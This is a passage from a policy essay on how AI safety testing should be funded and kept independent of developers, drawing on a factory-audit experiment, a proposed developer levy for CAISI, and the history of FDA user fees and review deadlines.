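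In the experiment, central payment separated auditors' pay from the factories they audited. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing their auditors, which matters just as much because a company could otherwise direct business to a lenient auditor even if someone else paid. The back-checks and accuracy bonuses made careless or dishonest work more likely to cost auditors money. The experiment introduced central payment, random assignment and back-checks together, so its results do not show how well central payment would have worked alone.

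The experiment tested the factory's influence over its auditor, not the regulator's incentive to fund research. The law already required the audits and specified what to measure, so nobody had to decide whether another study was worth its cost, and a cautious regulator could not choose to gather too little evidence. The results therefore support ending developers' control over auditors' pay, but they do not test the theory of Heyen and colleagues.

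The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI than to factories. A back-check works because two competent people who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely an AI agent behaves. In his example of an agent that books a flight, a test that checks only the booking would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Without a standard method, two honest auditors could disagree, and a bonus for agreement could encourage both to use the same simple test.

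Random assignment would also be difficult with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. A small firm that can test models for biological weapons risks may not be able to test them for cyberattack risks. The government could qualify auditors by subject and then choose at random among those qualified. It could also rotate auditors every few years, although each new one would need time to learn the developer's systems.

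### A levy on developers and the FDA's user fees

Under a levy, developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying their own testers directly. A public body would choose the tests and use the fund to hire people to run them. The amount each company paid would not depend on which auditor it got or what that auditor found.

The sums are small by the industry's standards. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold would have spent about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. It would pay $33 million a year under a 1% levy, so three such companies could provide the $100 million that the Great American AI Act proposed for CAISI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the related idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

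The closest American precedent is the fees that drug companies have paid to the FDA since 1992. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, describes this as industry directly funding the agency, whose total budget was $7.2 billion in 2024. The fees pay mainly for the FDA to assess applications, not for the trials, which each company still commissions separately. A testing levy would pay for the tests themselves.

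The two systems also differ in who controls the money. The FDA spends the fees it collects and also decides on approval. Congress renews the fee system every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry over how much companies will pay and how quickly the agency should finish its reviews. Paying the fee doesn't guarantee a company approval, but the negotiations give the industry regular opportunities to influence how the FDA works.

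The fees paid for extra staff and helped speed up approval. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that companies had withdrawn 3.5% of the drugs approved between 1993 and 2000 for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the years before the fees. The difference is small and based on few withdrawals, and other things changed over the same period.

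The deadlines that came with the fees may have done more harm than the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs in the two months before a deadline. These drugs were more likely than others to need serious new safety warnings later or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and difficult applications may also take longer to review. Still, the pattern is consistent with officials hurrying to meet deadlines and wrongly approving more drugs.

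Faster approval also has benefits. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, and that drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. On these estimates the system did more good than harm, even if it led to some additional false approvals. But the estimates cover the combined effect of money, staff and deadlines, so they do not show what would have happened if taxpayers had provided the same money.

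This evidence suggests that the law should fix the rate of a levy for AI testing, and that the levy should not depend on how quickly the tester finishes. Deadlines would still be of some use because models lose their commercial value quickly. If the tester missed one, the law could require the approver to say whether it would wait or decide without the results. Gottheimer's bill would instead automatically allow the developer to release the model, which could reward a company for slowing the tests down.

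A levy would also need a safeguard against Congress using the industry's money to replace CAISI's existing funding, which would leave the centre no better off. For drugs, the law makes part of the fee system conditional on continued public spending on reviews. A similar rule for AI would preserve some public funding for the centre if the industry slowed down and a levy based on development spending shrank.

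Jayapal's charter fees would resemble the FDA's system more than a separate research fund. The same authority would collect the fees, manage the tests and oversee the companies, so it could divert money from research to enforcement or approve fewer studies than the public needed. If the fees went to CAISI and another body decided whether models could be released, each company would lose its influence over its tester, and the body approving models would no longer control how much testing took place.
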